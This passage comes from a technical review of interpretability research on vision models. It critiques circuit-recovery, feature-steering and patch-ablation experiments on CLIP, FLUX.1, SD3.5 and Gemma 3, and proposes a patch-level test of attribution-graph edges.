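The controls replaced the circuit with random features, restored the outside features in random order, or did both. With a random circuit, the score stayed low even after all the outside features were restored. Ding and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary but not sufficient.

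The 4% is a large number of features, because it appears to be a share of all the features outside the circuit, active or not. CLIP's transcoders have 589,824 features, so 4% is about 23,600, while a circuit has 162 on average. Only about 29,500 features are active on a typical image, so nearly full recovery would then require about four fifths of them.

The jump between 3% and 4% is also hard to explain, because the features restored in that step are less active than the ones before them. The experiment supports the claim that the circuit's features matter, but not that a small circuit accounts for most of the model's behavior.

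### Steering an image generator

In DifFRACT, Mazur and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation by a chosen factor while the model generated an image, then had people label the results without knowing what had been changed. The most informative experiment concerned colour. FLUX.1 tends to paint some objects red even when the prompt requests another colour, as with "a white stop sign". They suppressed one image feature for red together with three text features, and varied only how they chose those three. Each row covers 8 prompts with 30 images each, labelled by one annotator:

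| How the three text features were chosen | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no features changed | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| None, red feature alone | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Activation on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Co-activation with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

Co-activation is a good baseline because it only requires finding text features that tend to be active when the red feature is. The graph beat it by 5.4 points, but the difference is not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model labelled the same images, that gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

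Most of the graph's failures came from one prompt, "A blue strawberry on a white plate". The graph's features destroyed about 33 objects, and 30 of them were the strawberries in that prompt's 30 images, possibly because red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

The graph also did better than co-activation on two other generators, although only the vision-language model judged those images. Among images that were red before the intervention, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% on FLUX.1[dev], compared with 62.7% for co-activation. On SD3.5-medium, the graph's features did so in 65.7%, compared with 41.4%. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects on both models.

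Another experiment had a better control than Ding and colleagues' random features. A graph for a feature that detects reflections had one dominant source, a similar feature one layer earlier. Suppressing that source removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images, according to the annotator. The vision-language model's labels were stricter, with only 16 removals. The controls were two other features from the same layer as the source, each with about 1% of its contribution. Suppressing them left all 85 images unchanged.

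The interventions also gave some support to negative edges, such as those from the "dog" text feature in the cat graph. Inverting this feature alone on dog prompts never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in 2.8% of images. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1%, though some of that increase may be because the combined test used different intervention strengths from the separate ones.

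Some edits had little effect. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text stream contained features for emptiness. When these features were strengthened, 12.5% of images had no cat, compared with 8.75% without the edit.

All these edits are far outside the model's normal range. In the colour test the factor was −80, so a feature with an activation of 0.5 acted as if its activation were −40. Large factors can damage an image for reasons unrelated to the graph. When Mazur and colleagues steered a pair of features for "left" and "right", a factor of 10 moved the red object to the right in 85% of images, but a factor of 30 ruined 59 of 80 images.

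### Testing a feature is not testing a route

Mazur and colleagues scale a feature at every position where it is active. This can show that the feature matters, but not which patch its effect came from. In the three-patch example, the fur feature contributed 1.05 from the ear and 0.40 from the muzzle. Removing the feature everywhere lowers the frozen target by 1.45. A graph with the two numbers swapped would predict the same drop, so the experiment couldn't reveal the mistake.

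One of their experiments shows why location matters, because the features they strengthened clearly affected colour, but usually in the wrong place. For prompts with a red and a blue object, they strengthened red text features that had small edges to a blue image feature. They expected the blue object to turn red. This happened in 25% of images, while in 62.5% the surroundings turned red instead.

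The circuits of Ding and colleagues have the same limitation, since they average each feature over the patches before building the graph.

### Removing patches instead of features

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) tested image locations directly in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. They trained transcoders for the language part of Gemma 3-4B-IT and had the model caption photographs. For a noun or adjective in the caption, they multiplied each feature's activation by its estimated effect on that word's score and added up the results at each image patch. They then set the 1, 5 or 10 patches with the highest totals to zero and measured how much the word's probability fell. If each patch corresponds to one of the model's 256 image tokens, ten patches are about 4% of the image.

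Patches chosen with transcoders lowered the probability more than patches chosen with sparse autoencoders, and made the model's next-word prediction less certain. The difference was clearest with five or ten patches. Damianos and colleagues show this on individual images and don't report an average drop over the dataset, so we can't judge how large or consistent the advantage is.

They also paired photographs with questions that don't need an image, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the top patches left the answer's probability almost unchanged. This is a useful check that removing patches doesn't disrupt the model in general, but it provides little evidence about whether the maps pick the right patches, because no patch should matter for that question. Removing the same number of random patches in the captioning task would have been more informative, but they don't report doing this.

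The ranking also comes from the attribution map, not the traced graph, so even a perfect result would show only that the chosen patches matter to the word. It would not test any path between them.

The same study found that the shape of a graph can help predict errors. A simple classifier used five measurements, including path length and the distance between connected tokens, to separate 100 hallucinated answers from 50 correct ones. Its AUC was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This could help detect errors, but a graph can predict hallucinations even if many of its edges are wrong.

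### A test for one feature at particular patches

To test whether fur on the ear really affects the muzzle, we need to remove the fur feature at the ear and compare the result with removing it somewhere else. Mazur and colleagues' ablation test already removes features at single positions, but without comparing them with other positions where the same feature is active. The full test could work as follows:

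1. Choose a source feature and a target at one patch. For every patch where the source is active, calculate its predicted contribution to the target.
2. Select the fewest patches that supply most of the total, for example 80%. Leave out the target's own patch, since the aim is to test movement between patches.
3. Choose equally many other patches where the source is active, with similar activations and at similar distances from the target. Draw several such control sets.
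4. Remove the source from the original model at the selected patches, and in separate runs at each control set. Record the change in the target's preactivation each time.
5. Repeat this for many targets and images.

The prediction needs to include indirect effects, because removing a feature from the original model also changes the features after it. The gradient G_p from the total map does this. For a set of patches P, a source with decoder vector d and activation z_p at patch p has the predicted effect

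$$\Delta_P = -\sum_{p \in P} z_p\, d^\top G_p$$

where G_p is the gradient at the point where the source's output enters the residual stream.

The fur feature must be about as active on the control patches as on the ear. If it is three times as active on the ear, removing it there may have a larger effect even if the target treats all the patches alike. CLIP's ViT-B/32 should usually provide enough control patches, since an active feature occurs at around 20 of the 50 tokens. The control sets should exclude high-norm patches and [CLS] because attention often treats them differently.

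Suppose the fur feature has an activation of 2.0 on ten patches. The graph predicts a change of −1.1 when we remove it from two ear patches and −0.1 when we remove it from two others. The possible results include:

| Change, ear patches | Change, control patches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.1 | The graph has the right feature and the right location |
| −1.0 | −0.9 | The feature matters, but the graph is wrong about where |
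| −0.1 | −0.1 | The graph overstates the effect, or the model compensates |

In the last case, repeating the runs with frozen attention shows whether a change in attention made up for the missing fur feature. Removing the feature from all ten patches shows whether its copies in the other patches made up for it.

If a feature is active on only one or two patches, we can add it instead of removing it. In the three-patch example, the virtual weights were 0.35 for the ear and 0.05 for the grass. Adding a small amount of the fur feature to the ear patch should therefore raise the target seven times as much as adding the same amount to the grass patch. Using the same amount at every patch also solves the matching problem.

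Even a good result confirms only where the effect starts and ends, not whether it passed through other patches. To test the direct route, we can leave the fur feature in place and subtract only the part that a head delivers from the ear to the muzzle:

$$z_j \, A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h N_j\, d$$

Here j is the ear, i is the muzzle, and N_j is the normalization before attention. Every other patch still receives its usual share. If the target is in the same layer as the head, the intervention mostly repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. It is a real test when several layers separate the head from the target, because the original attention and MLP layers in between can respond in ways that the frozen graph leaves out.
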